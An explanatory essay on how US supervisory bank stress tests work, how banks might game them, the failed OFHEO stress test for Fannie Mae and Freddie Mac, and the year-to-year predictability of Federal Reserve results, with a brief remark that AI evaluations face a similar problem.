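# Predictability and gaming of bank stress tests, with a comparison to AI evaluations

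## How a supervisory stress test works and what counts as gaming it

A supervisory stress test is a regulator's calculation of how a bank's capital would fare in a hypothetical severe recession. Capital is the money shareholders have put into a bank or left in it as past profit, and it absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors lose anything. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, ran the first coordinated US test in 2009, during the financial crisis, and made the tests a regular part of supervision from 2011. Since 2020 the result has been used directly in setting how much capital each large bank must hold.

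Banks can learn a stress test that is repeated each year in similar form, and they have a financial stake in the results. One bank may respond by taking less risk, as the regulator wants. Another may find where the calculation is too lenient and move its business there, so that its good result reflects its knowledge of the test more than its strength. AI developers have a similar problem because their systems face evaluations that are published and reused.

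### From a scenario to a capital requirement

The calculation starts with a scenario, a set of paths for unemployment, house prices, interest rates and other variables that are assumed rather than forecast. The harshest scenario, called "severely adverse", has 28 variables, according to the Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025), a rule proposal that also describes the existing test. Federal Reserve staff choose the path of unemployment first, then set the other measures of economic activity to move with it roughly as they have in past American recessions. They can also add a risk that looks unusually large at the time.

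Banks with large trading operations face an extra component, the global market shock, which applies a sudden set of price moves to their trading positions. Banks with substantial trading or custody businesses must also absorb the unexpected default of their largest counterparty (Federal Reserve, 2026).

The test also uses data that the banks file in monthly, quarterly and annual reports. Much of this data describes individual loans, including the borrower, terms and collateral. Twenty-one component models, which are sets of equations with fixed coefficients, combine the data with the scenario. Some project losses on loans, some project losses on securities and trading positions, some project revenue and expenses, and the rest add up the results.

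For most types of loan, the projected loss in a quarter is the product of three numbers: the probability that the borrower defaults, the share of the balance that the bank fails to recover, and the balance outstanding at default. A $200,000 mortgage with a 5% chance of default and a 40% loss after default adds $4,000 to the projected loss. The scenario mainly affects the probability of default, which rises with unemployment. For some loans it also affects the share lost, which grows as house prices fall.

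These models are deliberately coarse. *Supervisory Stress Tests* (Hirtle and Lehnert, 2014), an account of the American regime by two Federal Reserve economists, explains that the parameters reflect average behaviour across many banks and make little allowance for persistent differences between them. Two banks that report identical loans get identical projected losses, even if one lends more carefully than the other. For certain loan types, the Federal Reserve assumes that every defaulted loan in the category loses the same fixed percentage. Using coarse models makes results comparable across banks and keeps the projections independent of the banks' preferences. It also means that loans with the same modelled risk can differ considerably in actual risk, and a bank is well placed to know which of its loans are riskier.

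The models project a bank's capital over nine quarters. In each quarter, revenue adds to capital, while losses and the money set aside for the next four quarters of expected loan losses reduce it. The models count all trading losses from the market shock in the first quarter, so those losses lower capital in every later quarter too. The models then project several capital ratios for each quarter. The one that matters most here is the CET1 ratio, which is common equity tier 1 capital, the most loss-absorbing kind, divided by risk-weighted assets. Risk-weighted assets are the bank's assets, each scaled up or down by a regulatory measure of its riskiness.

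The test measures a bank's fall in capital to the lowest point of its projected capital ratio, whenever that occurs. Bank of America had a CET1 ratio of 11.9% at the end of 2024. In the 2025 test, its projected ratio fell to 10.2% and had recovered to 10.7% by the end of the nine quarters, according to the Federal Reserve's *Appendix A* of results for individual banks. The relevant fall is therefore 1.7 percentage points.

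The Federal Reserve's *Regulations Q, Y, and YY* (2020) turned that fall into a requirement, the stress capital buffer:

*Stress capital buffer = (starting CET1 ratio − lowest projected CET1 ratio) + planned dividends, or 2.5% if that sum is smaller.*

The dividend add-on equals the common stock dividends that the bank plans to pay in the fourth to seventh quarters of the projection, as a percentage of risk-weighted assets in the quarter when the ratio is lowest. Several commenters on the rule called the add-on unnecessary because other rules already restrict payouts by weak banks. The Federal Reserve kept it, arguing that many banks had continued to pay out large sums in the last crisis without much thought for how long the downturn might last.

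According to the Federal Reserve's *Large Bank Capital Requirements* (2026), the buffer is added to a minimum CET1 ratio of 4.5% that is the same for every bank, and the most systemically important banks also have a surcharge of at least 1%. A bank whose ratio drops below the total faces limits on dividends, share repurchases and discretionary bonuses. Banks therefore have an incentive to seek a smaller buffer, which leaves them more capital to pay out or lend against.

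A hypothetical bank has $100bn of risk-weighted assets and $12bn of CET1 capital, a ratio of 12%. Its assets are $50bn of loan type A and $50bn of loan type B, both with a risk weight of 100%. In the severely adverse scenario, the models project losses of 8% on A ($4bn) and 4% on B ($2bn), and the bank earns $3bn of revenue over the same period. Ignoring tax, its capital falls by $3bn to $9bn, and its CET1 ratio falls by 3.0 points to 9%. This fall plus planned dividends, worth 0.5% of risk-weighted assets, gives a buffer of 3.5%. With the 4.5% minimum, the bank must hold a CET1 ratio of at least 8%.

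### A fixed balance sheet and a scenario that came later

A bank can protect its capital ratio in a recession by shrinking the denominator, its risk-weighted assets. If the invented bank could promise to cut these by a fifth as the recession unfolded, its $9bn of remaining capital would be 11.25% of the remaining $80bn, and most of the projected fall in the ratio would disappear (leaving aside the revenue it would give up). Hirtle and Lehnert point to this incentive where banks project their own balance sheets. Shrinking this way is bad for everybody else, because a bank does it by refusing to lend, and if banks all do so at once, they deepen the recession.

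The Federal Reserve prevents this by assuming that every bank's assets stay at their current level for all nine quarters, so that no bank can "shrink to health", in the phrase of its 2025 proposal. Before the 2020 rule, it assumed that balance sheets would grow. Some commenters wanted to keep that harsher assumption because banks' balance sheets have grown in periods of stress, while others wanted trading assets to decline along with the markets. The constant balance sheet is a simplification somewhere between the two. As Hirtle and Lehnert mention, it oddly implies that loans that go bad are replaced by assets that never lose anything.

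The assumption applies to what happens after the projection starts. It does not limit what the bank chooses to hold at the start, so the start date matters.

Traditionally the Federal Reserve took each bank's balance sheet as it stood on 31 December, the jump-off date. It published the scenarios by 15 February and announced results in June, and the new buffers applied for twelve months from 1 October. Trading positions had a separate as-of date for the market shock, which changed from year to year within a window from 1 October to 1 March. The loans under test were already on the books by the time a bank could read the scenario, so gaming the test meant using previous tests to anticipate next year's.

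The Federal Reserve published projected loss rates by loan category for each bank along with the results, so every summer a bank could see which of its loans had high projected losses. From 2013 it also published a policy statement on how it designs scenarios. Some of this predictability was deliberate. Hirtle and Lehnert note that supervisors often explain their procedure so that banks can foresee, up to a point, how severe the scenario will be. To profit from this, the hypothetical bank needs only a fair guess that A will again have a higher projected loss rate than B, not the exact path of unemployment. A change in the scenario's emphasis could make that guess wrong. If A were home mortgages and B loans on office buildings, a year with a milder fall in house prices and a steeper fall in commercial property prices might reverse the ranking.

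In 2020, many commenters asked the Federal Reserve to publish draft scenarios for comment. The Federal Reserve listed window dressing, a temporary change to the balance sheet around a measurement date, among the drawbacks. Banks that saw a draft in the autumn would still have had weeks to rearrange what they would hold on 31 December. When the Federal Reserve (2025) later proposed an annual comment period, it also proposed moving the jump-off date from 31 December to 30 September, before the 15 October deadline for draft scenarios that the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2025) describes. The Federal Reserve (2026) finalised its transparency changes on 30 September 2026.

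### Four ways to a smaller buffer

Suppose the invented bank concludes from past results that A is expensive, and before the jump-off date it moves $20bn from A to B.

| | $50bn in A, $50bn in B | $30bn in A, $70bn in B |
|---|---|---|
| Modelled losses | $6.0bn | $5.2bn |
| Projected fall in CET1 ratio | 3.0 points | 2.2 points |
| Stress capital buffer | 3.5% | 2.7% |
| Losses in a real recession if B loses 4% | $6.0bn | $5.2bn |
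| Losses in a real recession if B loses 10% | $9.0bn | $9.4bn |

The buffer drops by 0.8 points, which frees $0.8bn of capital. Whether that is good depends on the loss rate B would actually suffer, which does not appear in the test.

If the models are right and B would lose 4%, the bank's risk has fallen by as much as its requirement. The test exists partly to encourage this kind of real risk reduction. A bank does nothing wrong by studying the test closely, seeing in the published results that a line of business does badly in recessions, and getting out of it.

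If B would really lose 10%, the same trade is a shift into assets whose risk the model understates. True losses rise by $0.4bn while the requirement falls. If the bank also paid the freed $0.8bn to shareholders, it would enter the recession with $11.2bn of capital, earn $3bn, lose $9.4bn and end with $4.8bn. Its ratio would be barely above the 4.5% minimum, although the test would have projected a low point of 9%.

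There are many cases in between. If the true loss rate on B is 6%, for example, the move lowers real losses from $7.0bn to $6.6bn, half the improvement that the models show. From here on, gaming means improving the measured result without a matching fall in the risk that the test is meant to measure, so half of this bank's gain is gaming. The definition doesn't depend on motive. The bank's managers may sincerely believe that the models are too hard on A and about right on B, and a bank that drifts into B because its competitors are doing so ends up with the same exposure as one that planned it. Once the invented bank has moved $25bn, its buffer reaches the 2.5% floor and moving more brings no further relief, so banks already at the floor have little reason to make the trade.

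Telling the two apart takes a measure of risk that does not come from the regulator's models, such as later defaults or interest rates, which are available sooner. Lenders usually charge more for riskier loans, so a bank whose modelled losses fall while the average yield on its new loans rises deserves suspicion. Comparing the bank with similar banks outside the test, or with itself before and after a change in the model, also helps. If lending moves towards B only at tested banks, and only once the models begin to favour B, ordinary business reasons become a less likely explanation.

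Window dressing can work even when the model has no errors. The bank moves its $20bn in the last days of December and moves it back in January. The models correctly measure a portfolio that the bank held for a week, and the resulting buffer applies for a full year from the following October. This is more plausible for securities and trading positions than for loans, which are slow to sell, and it is harder when the market-shock date changes every year. The bank has to change the mix of its holdings, because the buffer is a percentage and not a dollar amount. If assets, revenue and losses all shrank by a tenth, the ratio would still fall by 3.0 points. Comparing holdings on the reporting date with daily or monthly figures before and after it can reveal the reversal. A change that lasts through the spring is not window dressing, though it may still be a shift into risks the model underestimates.

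Favourable modelling improves a bank's estimated result without changing its portfolio. If the invented bank supplied its own projections and put losses on B at 3% instead of 4%, its buffer would fall from 3.5% to 3.0%. Hirtle and Lehnert give this incentive to play down losses as a reason for supervisors to build independent models. The Federal Reserve has nevertheless relied partly on banks' figures. Its 2009 test mixed banks' projections with its own, and until 2014 it used the banks' own projections of their balance sheets. In the trading book, it still applies its shocks to valuations and sensitivities that the banks supply. A sensitivity is an estimate of how much a position gains or loses when a market price moves. European authorities instead let banks produce the results, which the authorities then review.

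A supervisor can look for gaming in banks' loss estimates by holding the portfolio fixed and changing the model. It can run its own equations on a bank's loans, or give several banks the same hypothetical portfolio and see which reports the smallest loss. A gap may have an honest explanation, since a bank may know things about its borrowers that an industry-average model misses. But honest differences should fall on both sides of the supervisor's figure. If nearly all the estimates err in the banks' favour, and err most at banks close to a limit, better information is a much less plausible explanation.

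All of these checks are limited by the same lack of data, because the test concerns losses in a severe recession and most years do not contain one. Loan type B can have tiny losses for a decade and still lose 10% when unemployment doubles, so low losses after a bank moves into B do not show whether the bank cut its risk or only its capital requirement. Yields and market prices help because they reflect investors' guesses about bad times, but before 2008 those guesses were badly wrong about American mortgages.

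## 1992–2008: the published stress test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

The US government tied capital requirements for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to a supervisory stress test years before the Federal Reserve tested any bank. These government-sponsored companies buy home loans from lenders. They package many of the loans into securities and guarantee investors against default for a fee. They keep others as investments, funded largely with borrowed money. By June 2008 they held or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of mortgage debt. Their regulator tested them every quarter with a model it had published in full, and they always passed on the figures reported at the time. The government took them over in September 2008.

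The economists Frame, Gerardi and Willen later rebuilt part of the model to find out what had gone wrong. Most of what follows comes from their paper, *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (2015).

### A scenario set by Congress

A 1992 act created the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO) to supervise the two companies and imposed two capital requirements on them. One was a simple ratio, 2.5% of balance-sheet assets plus 0.45% of off-balance-sheet guarantees. The other came from a stress test, which required each company to hold enough capital to survive ten years of bad interest rates and heavy mortgage defaults, plus another 30% of that amount to cover management and operational failures. A company had to meet both requirements, so the larger one determined how much capital it needed.

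Congress wrote much of the scenario. The yield on ten-year Treasury bonds would either rise by 75% or fall by 50%, with changes generally capped at six percentage points. OFHEO spread the change over the first year and held the yield at its new level for the remaining nine years. In the first published results, for 31 March 2002, OFHEO (2002) applied a rise of 3.71 points and a fall of 2.47 points. Both were well below the cap because rates were already low.

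For defaults, the act required OFHEO to find the worst losses on loans made over at least two consecutive years in neighbouring states that together had at least 5% of the US population. OFHEO chose loans made in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi and Oklahoma in 1983 and 1984, which had an average ten-year default rate of 14.9%. It then applied house price growth in that part of the country from 1984 to 1993 to the companies' loans nationwide. On this path, prices rise by 2% over the first ten quarters, then fall by 11% from peak to trough.

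The act also required public notice and comment, and publication of the test in enough detail for anyone with the relevant data to apply it. OFHEO's acting director, Mark Kinsey, told Congress in 1999 that the model "can't be a black box" and that the companies had to be able to anticipate their requirements. OFHEO issued the final rule in September 2001, after proposals in 1996 and 1999, and printed the equations and coefficients in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. It began using the rule to classify the companies' capital in the third quarter of 2002, a decade after the act.

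### From a mortgage to a capital requirement

Thirty-year fixed-rate mortgages made up about three-quarters of the companies' business. In each quarter of the projection, the model gives such a loan some chance of defaulting, some chance of early repayment, and otherwise assumes that it continues:

*Probability of default = e^D / (1 + e^D + e^P)*

D and P are scores for default and early repayment, each the sum of coefficients for the loan's characteristics. The default score depends on the loan's age, its original size relative to the value of the house (the loan-to-value ratio), and the probability that the borrower now owes more than the house is worth. It also depends on whether the borrower is an investor and whether they have passed up good chances to refinance. OFHEO estimated the coefficients from a 10% sample of the companies' loans, all made between 1979 and 1997.

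Rising house prices also made the test easier to pass by reducing the loss after a default. OFHEO assumed that a repossessed house would fetch 61% of its estimated value, and that foreclosure and resale would cost 20% of the loan balance. In an example OFHEO gave, a typical loan went from 95% of the house's current value in early 1998 to 72% in March 2002 as prices rose. Leaving aside unpaid interest, insurance and discounting, the loss on that loan if it defaulted would fall from 56% of its balance to 35%.

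OFHEO combined these losses with fee income and the cash flows from the rest of each company's business. The requirement was the capital needed to survive the worse of the two interest rate paths, plus the 30%. In March 2002 this came to $20.2bn for Fannie Mae, which had $26.3bn, and $5.7bn for Freddie Mac, which had $21.4bn. Both companies needed more capital under the simple ratio, $24.6bn for Fannie Mae and $19.4bn for Freddie Mac.

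OFHEO's director called the test a success. Joseph Stiglitz, Jonathan Orszag and Peter Orszag concluded in a 2002 paper for Fannie Mae that companies meeting the standard had an insolvency risk of "effectively zero". For 24 quarters both companies reported capital above both requirements, although Fannie Mae's corrected accounts later showed a shortfall against the simple ratio in 2002 and 2003. At the end of March 2008, when house prices were well into their decline, the test still showed that both had substantially more capital than they needed for ten years of stress. On 6 September regulators placed them in conservatorship, a form of government control, and the Treasury eventually provided $187.5bn.

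### Rebuilding the default model

Frame and colleagues could not get OFHEO's data, so they used commercial records from large mortgage servicers for 1993 to 2009, which identify loans belonging to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Average loan sizes, interest rates and loan-to-value ratios in these records were close to those for the two companies' full portfolios.

They compared the published model with two alternatives. One kept OFHEO's equations but re-estimated the coefficients every quarter from the latest seven years of data. The other also added credit scores, loan documentation, local unemployment and county house prices. To separate errors in the model from errors in the scenario, they first gave all three models the house prices and interest rates that actually followed.

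The published model predicted defaults badly even with perfect foresight about the economy. Its errors were fairly small from 2002 to 2006, but it later predicted a two-year default rate of around 0.5%, when the actual rate was about 2.0% by the end of 2007 and 2.5% in 2008. Re-estimating the coefficients cut the errors after 2006 by about half. A loan above 90% of the house's value was about four times as likely to default as one below 60% in data from before 2000, and 16 times as likely in data from 2001 to 2008. The version with extra variables captured the sharp rise in defaults but predicted too many from 2008 to 2010.

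The economists then returned to OFHEO's scenario and calculated the capital needed to cover credit losses on these mortgages. The table gives net losses in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) of the loans outstanding. The legal minimum capital for guarantees was 45 basis points.

| Default model | Projected loss at the takeover | First above 45, OFHEO's house prices | First above 45, actual house prices after 2006 |
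|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 51 | Third quarter of 2008 | Fourth quarter of 2007 |
| Re-estimated | 170 | Fourth quarter of 2007 | Almost a year earlier |
| Re-estimated, with extra variables | 370 | Second quarter of 2007 | By the third quarter of 2006 |

The last column replaces OFHEO's 11% fall with the actual fall of almost 18%. OFHEO's fall also came later. *Supervisory Stress Tests, Model Risk, and Model Disclosure* (Frame, Gerardi and Willen, 2013), an earlier draft of the paper, reports that prices were down 9% after ten quarters of the actual bust. In OFHEO's scenario, they were still up 2% at that point. Mortgages are most likely to default in their first few years, so the scenario put little stress on new loans when they were most vulnerable.

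These calculations cover only credit risk on one kind of mortgage, not the rest of the capital requirement. They also omit adjustments that OFHEO made to make its model match the defaults of the 1983 and 1984 loans. The economists doubt that this biases their results much, but the 51 basis points only approximate what the official model would have produced.

Even the best version of the test gave no warning until 2006, because it counted only loans already on the books. More than half of the companies' mortgages that defaulted in 2008 had been made in 2006 and 2007. Taken literally, the results mean that the companies could have survived the same bust two years earlier with no capital, which the economists find implausible. The test left out future loans because of the act, as *OFHEO's Risk-Based Capital Stress Test* explains. In that 2002 report, the GAO, Congress's audit office, advised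 against adding future loans because any guess about them would be speculative.

### A stale model, a mild scenario, or a rule the companies exploited

There is strong evidence that the model's coefficients were out of date. Updating only the coefficients more than triples the projected loss and moves the warning three quarters earlier. It is less fair to criticize OFHEO for leaving out the extra variables, since researchers working after the crash knew which ones to try, and credit scores were not available when OFHEO built the model.

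The mild scenario also contributed, as the last column of the table shows, but it is harder to call a mistake, because the national fall in house prices had no precedent in the available indices and credit rating agencies missed it too. Frame and colleagues point out that a scenario harsh enough to rule out any failure could cost more than it saved, but they criticise OFHEO for letting prices rise at the start of the scenario.

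The paper only suggests that the companies deliberately exploited the test. It argues that full disclosure would have allowed them to take risks the model captured badly. The 2013 draft names examples of such risks, including loans to borrowers with weak credit histories and loans with very high loan-to-value ratios, and lists the gaming of disclosed models among its lessons. The 2015 version drops that lesson. Neither version tests whether the companies exploited the test in this way.

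According to OFHEO, both companies had copies of the test, built it into their business and had managed their activities to meet it since the 1999 proposal. Over three years, the face value of Fannie Mae's derivatives rose by 172% and Freddie Mac's by 248%. OFHEO attributed this to extensive hedging against interest rate changes. Such hedging usually reduces a real risk, so it is gaming only to the extent that the hedges worked on the test's two prescribed rate paths and not on others. OFHEO's figures don't show how far that was the case. In any event, most of the losses from 2008 to 2010 came from mortgage defaults.

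The evidence that the companies exploited the test's default model is weak. The 10th-percentile credit score among new loans fell from 650 in 1999 to 625 by 2007. Loans with little or no documentation rose from almost none to 10% of new loans in 2003, but lenders may simply have started reporting them. If the companies had bought many risky loans because the model ignored credit scores and documentation, adding those variables should have noticeably raised its default forecasts. Adding them barely changed the total, although credit scores did help identify which loans would default.

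The companies also had little to gain from a lower stress test result, because the simple ratio always required more capital. A bank whose stress capital buffer is already at the 2.5% floor is in much the same position. A lenient model could still do harm even if the companies had no plan to exploit it, because they could add riskier loans without holding extra capital for the risk as long as the stress test requirement stayed below the ratio. To show exploitation, a researcher would have to identify loans whose risk the model understated and compare the companies' purchases of them before and after 1999, ideally against those of lenders not subject to the rule.

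### Whether publication froze the model

Frame and colleagues believe that disclosure helps explain why OFHEO never re-estimated its default model. Any change required public notice and comment, clearance by other agencies and republication, and the companies could work out how much it would cost them. This is the historical evidence of ossification, the tendency of a published or rule-bound test to stay the same while risks change. The Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr later cited ossification as a reason not to disclose the Fed's own models.

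But OFHEO did change its published rule. OFHEO's *Risk-Based Capital* (2002) amended the treatment of counterparties, loans on apartment buildings and refinancing of the companies' debt only six months after the final rule. OFHEO (2003) amended the rule again, and the agency made technical changes in December 2006.

OFHEO proposed its last amendment in December 2007, with new equations for the loss on each defaulted loan. The old ones understated losses on single-family mortgages, according to the summary in Justia's *Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight Office June 25, 2008* (2008). OFHEO (2008) announced the final rule in June, after 90 days of public comment, and it took effect on 25 June, less than seven months after the proposal. OFHEO could therefore correct a published formula that was too lenient, even while the companies were under strain. It had promised in 2002 that the rule would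 evolve as methods improved, but it never updated the default coefficients.

Even a seven-month delay would have removed most or all of the benefit of re-estimation, which brought the warning forward by only three quarters, because new coefficients would have arrived two or three quarters late. OFHEO might have avoided the delay by publishing a procedure for re-estimating the model and letting the coefficients change with each quarter's data. Arguably, that would have met the act's requirement that anyone with the relevant data could apply the test.

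Political pressure may also explain why OFHEO left the model alone. OFHEO depended on Congress for its budget every year, and the two companies spent $172.4m on lobbying between 1998 and 2007. After OFHEO investigated Fannie Mae's accounting, a provision in its initial 2005 budget held back money until its director was replaced. Under such pressure, OFHEO might well have left a secret model alone too. The paper can't separate the effect of disclosure from that of political pressure because there is no unpublished version of the test to compare, and according to a footnote in the 2013 draft, the exact reason is unclear. At most, the episode suggests that formal rulemaking made updates harder for a weak agency with powerful opponents. A regulator with more independence and a fixed schedule for re-estimation might have published its model and kept it current.

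Even if OFHEO had kept the test secret, it would still have had to use the parts of the scenario that Congress had put in the act, including the interest rate shocks and the formula for choosing the worst regional losses. Congress rewrote that section of the law on 30 July 2008 (U.S. Code, 2018 edition), less than six weeks before the takeover.

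## 2009–2015: an annual test whose results became predictable

The Federal Reserve launched its first test of the largest banks in February 2009, five months after the government took over Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. It published the scenario and the results, but unlike OFHEO it kept its equations private. Even so, by 2014 anyone with the previous year's results could make a good guess at the new ones.

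### From crisis measure to yearly routine

The 2009 test, the Supervisory Capital Assessment Program (SCAP), covered 19 bank holding companies. Unemployment had risen from 5% to 9% in a year, and investors couldn't tell how much more the banks would lose. In his speech *Stress Testing Banks*, Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke (2013) recalled that supervisors had so little time that they started from the banks' own loss estimates and adjusted them. In May 2009, supervisors published projected losses for each bank and type of loan, information they traditionally kept confidential. Ten of the banks had to raise a total of $75bn in equity, and the government was ready to provide capital if they needed it.

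There was no test in 2010. In 2011 the Federal Reserve began the Comprehensive Capital Analysis and Review (CCAR), an annual review of whether each bank had enough capital and planned sensibly for its future needs. That year the Fed published the scenario but no results for individual banks. Since 2013 the test results have come from the Dodd-Frank Act Stress Test (DFAST), named after the 2010 law that made annual tests compulsory. In CCAR, the Fed used those results and supervisors' opinions of each bank's planning to decide whether the bank could pay dividends and buy back shares. In 2014 the tests expanded to 30 banks.

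Later tests kept much of the 2009 design. Hirtle's *The past and future of supervisory stress testing design* traces several of its features to the decision to judge banks by their regulatory capital ratios. Profits add to capital, so supervisors had to project a bank's revenue and expenses in a recession as well as its bad loans.

The scenarios and models became more elaborate. The number of variables in the scenario rose from nine in 2011 to 28 in 2014. By 2013, according to Bernanke, the Federal Reserve was using more than 40 models and had data on over 350 million household loans.

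### A recession built around unemployment

The Federal Reserve's *Policy Statement on the Scenario Design Framework for Stress Testing* (2013) explained how staff would write each year's scenario. In the severely adverse scenario, unemployment would rise by 3 to 5 percentage points over six to eight quarters. If that increase left the rate below 10%, staff would in most cases raise the peak to 10%, roughly the level reached in the last three severe American recessions. They expected a typical rise of about 4 points, with larger rises when they thought risk had built up in the financial system.

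These rules make the most important number in the scenario easy to predict. If unemployment starts at 7.25%, a typical rise of 4 points takes it to 11.25%, which was the peak in the 2014 test. If it starts at 4.5%, even the maximum rise of 5 points takes it to just 9.5%, so the 10% floor sets the peak. The same happens whenever unemployment starts below 5%, whatever staff think about the level of risk. The Federal Reserve wanted the floor because a boom can hide growing risks, and a scenario that became milder in good times would let banks run down their capital just before they needed it.

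Staff could project GDP, inflation and short-term interest rates from their fairly stable relationships with unemployment. House prices were harder to project because they don't fall in every recession. Using their average path would have understated the danger, so the policy suggested giving more weight to recessions in which they did fall. Staff would then add "salient risks", such as a crash in an asset that looked overpriced or an unusually bad recession abroad. The policy described the recession part of the scenario as staying within a predictable range, and these additions as far less predictable.

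Some commenters wanted the scenario to be more predictable and suggested tying it to historical episodes or giving it a fixed probability. Others worried that it would become outdated if the Federal Reserve had too little discretion over it. The Federal Reserve kept its discretion, whereas OFHEO never had any over the parts of its scenario that Congress had written into law.

The first two scenarios in the table below come from the Federal Reserve's *Dodd-Frank Act Stress Test 2013* (2013) and *Dodd-Frank Act Stress Test 2014* (2014). The third comes from its *Supervisory Scenarios* for the 2019 test, and the last from one of its announcements (2026).

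| Test | Peak unemployment | House prices | Commercial property prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 12% | Down more than 20% | Down by a similar amount |
| 2014 | 11.25%, up 4 points | Down 25% | Down nearly 35% |
| 2019 | 10% | Down about 25% | Down about 35% |
| 2026 | 10%, up nearly 5.5 points | Down about 30% | Down 39% |

Unemployment also peaked at 10% in the 2016 and 2017 scenarios, and share prices fell by 50% in both, according to ABA Banking Journal (2016) and ABA Banking Journal (2017). Unemployment reached the same peak in the 2022 scenario, for which Banking Exchange's *Fed Board releases annual stress tests for banks* reported a rise of 5.75 points. The size of the rise changed mostly because unemployment started from a different level.

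Interest rates varied more. The 2016 scenario had negative short-term rates. The Federal Reserve dropped these the next year and made the fall in commercial property prices larger, according to its *Supervisory Scenarios* for 2017. In the 2018 scenario, the yield on ten-year Treasury bonds stayed flat throughout the recession, and in the 2019 scenario it fell. A fall in yields raises the value of bonds a bank already owns, so a bank with many long-term bonds could do quite differently in two scenarios with the same peak unemployment.

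The results could also change a lot even when the scenario's main numbers were familiar. Unemployment rose more in the 2019 scenario than in the 2018 one, yet the Federal Reserve's *Dodd-Frank Act Stress Test 2022* (2022) shows that the projected fall in the banks' combined CET1 ratio shrank from 3.6 percentage points to 2.3. Changes in the banks tested and in their holdings may explain part of the difference.

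The Federal Reserve has written more rules for itself over time. Its *Amendments to Policy Statement on the Scenario Design Framework for Stress Testing* (2019) added a guide for house prices and clarified that the unemployment rate could rise by less than 4 percentage points under some conditions. In 2025 the Federal Reserve proposed guides for seven more domestic variables.

### How closely one year's results followed the last

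In *Are the Federal Reserve's Stress Test Results Predictable?*, Glasserman and Tangirala (2015) collected the published loan losses from the tests of 2009, 2012, 2013 and 2014. Eighteen banks took part in all four. The spread of projected loss rates in 2009 differed clearly from those in the later tests, but the three later spreads were statistically indistinguishable, even though the scenarios had gained variables and the 2014 test had added banks.

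They then compared each bank's projected loss on each type of loan with the next year's figure. The correlation was 0.96 between 2012 and 2013 and 0.99 between 2013 and 2014, where 1 would mean that the two years' figures lay exactly on a straight line.

Those correlations use losses in dollars, and much of the agreement comes from the size of the banks. A bank with an enormous mortgage book will have large projected mortgage losses every year, almost regardless of the scenario. Loss rates, which divide the loss by the amount lent, remove this effect. The economists calculated their correlations too:

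| Type of loan | Loss rates in 2012 and 2013 | Loss rates in 2013 and 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| First mortgages | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| Second mortgages and similar loans | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| Business loans | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Commercial property loans | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Credit cards | 0.66 | 0.98 |
| Other consumer loans | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| Other loans | 0.17 | 0.55 |
| All types together | 0.58 | 0.74 |

Every correlation rose, which supports the claim that the test was becoming more predictable, but some were still low. For second mortgages, the 2013 losses in dollars explain 94% of the variation between banks in 2014 (measured in logarithms), while the 2013 loss rates explain only about 17%. In the 2013 test, the Federal Reserve projected that Goldman Sachs would lose 49.8% of its small portfolio of business loans; a year later, no bank's rate on such loans was above 11.4%. Excluding this outlier raises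 the correlations for all loan types together to 0.84 and 0.90.

A bank's overall projected loss rate was steadier than its projected rates on particular types of loans, because a higher projection for one type tended to come with a lower projection for another. So a bank could predict its total projected losses better than those on each type of loan.

A comparison within the 2014 test surprised the economists more. That year the Federal Reserve published results for a milder "adverse" scenario as well as the severely adverse one. The milder scenario centered instead on a jump in the long-term Treasury yield to 5.75%, and house prices fell by only about 10%. Each scenario consisted of 28 variables over nine quarters, or 252 numbers, so a bank could easily have done relatively well on mortgages in one scenario and relatively badly in the other.

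The relative losses on different types of loan barely changed between the two scenarios. For the average bank, loss rates in the milder scenario explained 96% of the variation across loan types in the harsher one. Bank of America's losses were a little more than 25% worse across loan types. Some of this similarity is unsurprising, since credit cards lose more than mortgages in almost any recession. But the economists also compared different banks' losses on the same type of loan, and for each type the milder scenario explained at least 90% of the variation in the harsher one. They concluded that the pattern was probably an artefact of the test, because real portfolios should respond to different shocks in more complicated ways.

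They also checked whether the 2014 results gave investors new information. If so, the share prices of banks that did worse than expected should have fallen relative to the market the next day. They found no significant relationship between how a bank did relative to expectations and its share price movement. This is weak evidence, since it rests on one day's returns for 17 banks, but it contrasts with earlier research, which found that the 2009 results were informative about banks that needed more capital.

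Glasserman and Tangirala accept that supervisors could keep a predictable test, which still makes banks invest in measuring their risks. Their alternative is to make the test more varied. The easiest way would be to build the adverse and severely adverse scenarios around different kinds of trouble. Supervisors could also run many more scenarios, or model how one bank's problems spread to others and how falling capital affects a bank's access to cash.

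The 2014 results suggest that varying the scenarios' themes might do little to make the test less predictable. The two scenarios that year had different themes, but loan losses still moved together, presumably because both scenarios combined higher unemployment with lower property prices. To get a different ranking of loans, the Federal Reserve would have to change how those variables move relative to each other, for instance by pairing a severe housing downturn with a mild rise in unemployment. In 2019 it instead made the adverse scenario a milder version of the severely adverse one.

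### Why predictable results are not evidence of gaming

A stress test can be predictable because it is working properly. If a bank holds much the same loans as last year and the scenario is about as severe, an accurate test should give much the same result. Glasserman and Tangirala acknowledge this, and add that the Federal Reserve's models were changing less as they matured. They worry that a bank will optimise for the test and take on risks that are harder to detect, but they have no data on whether any bank did.

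Large-scale gaming would have made the results less predictable while it was happening. When the invented bank from earlier moves $20bn from loan type A to loan type B, its projected losses change from $4.0bn on A and $2.0bn on B to $2.4bn and $2.8bn. If many banks had made changes of that size between the 2013 and 2014 tests, it would have been hard to predict the 2014 losses from the 2013 losses. The correlation of 0.99 suggests that few banks made such changes.

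Some kinds of gaming would leave the correlations high, though. A bank might have rearranged its loans before 2012. It might replace safe borrowers with riskier ones whom the models treat as identical, which would raise its real risk but not its projected losses. Or it might window-dress its balance sheet the same way before every test, which would make the results repeat. Correlations also don't measure the general level of losses. If every bank's projected losses fell by a fifth, the correlation between the two years would be perfect.

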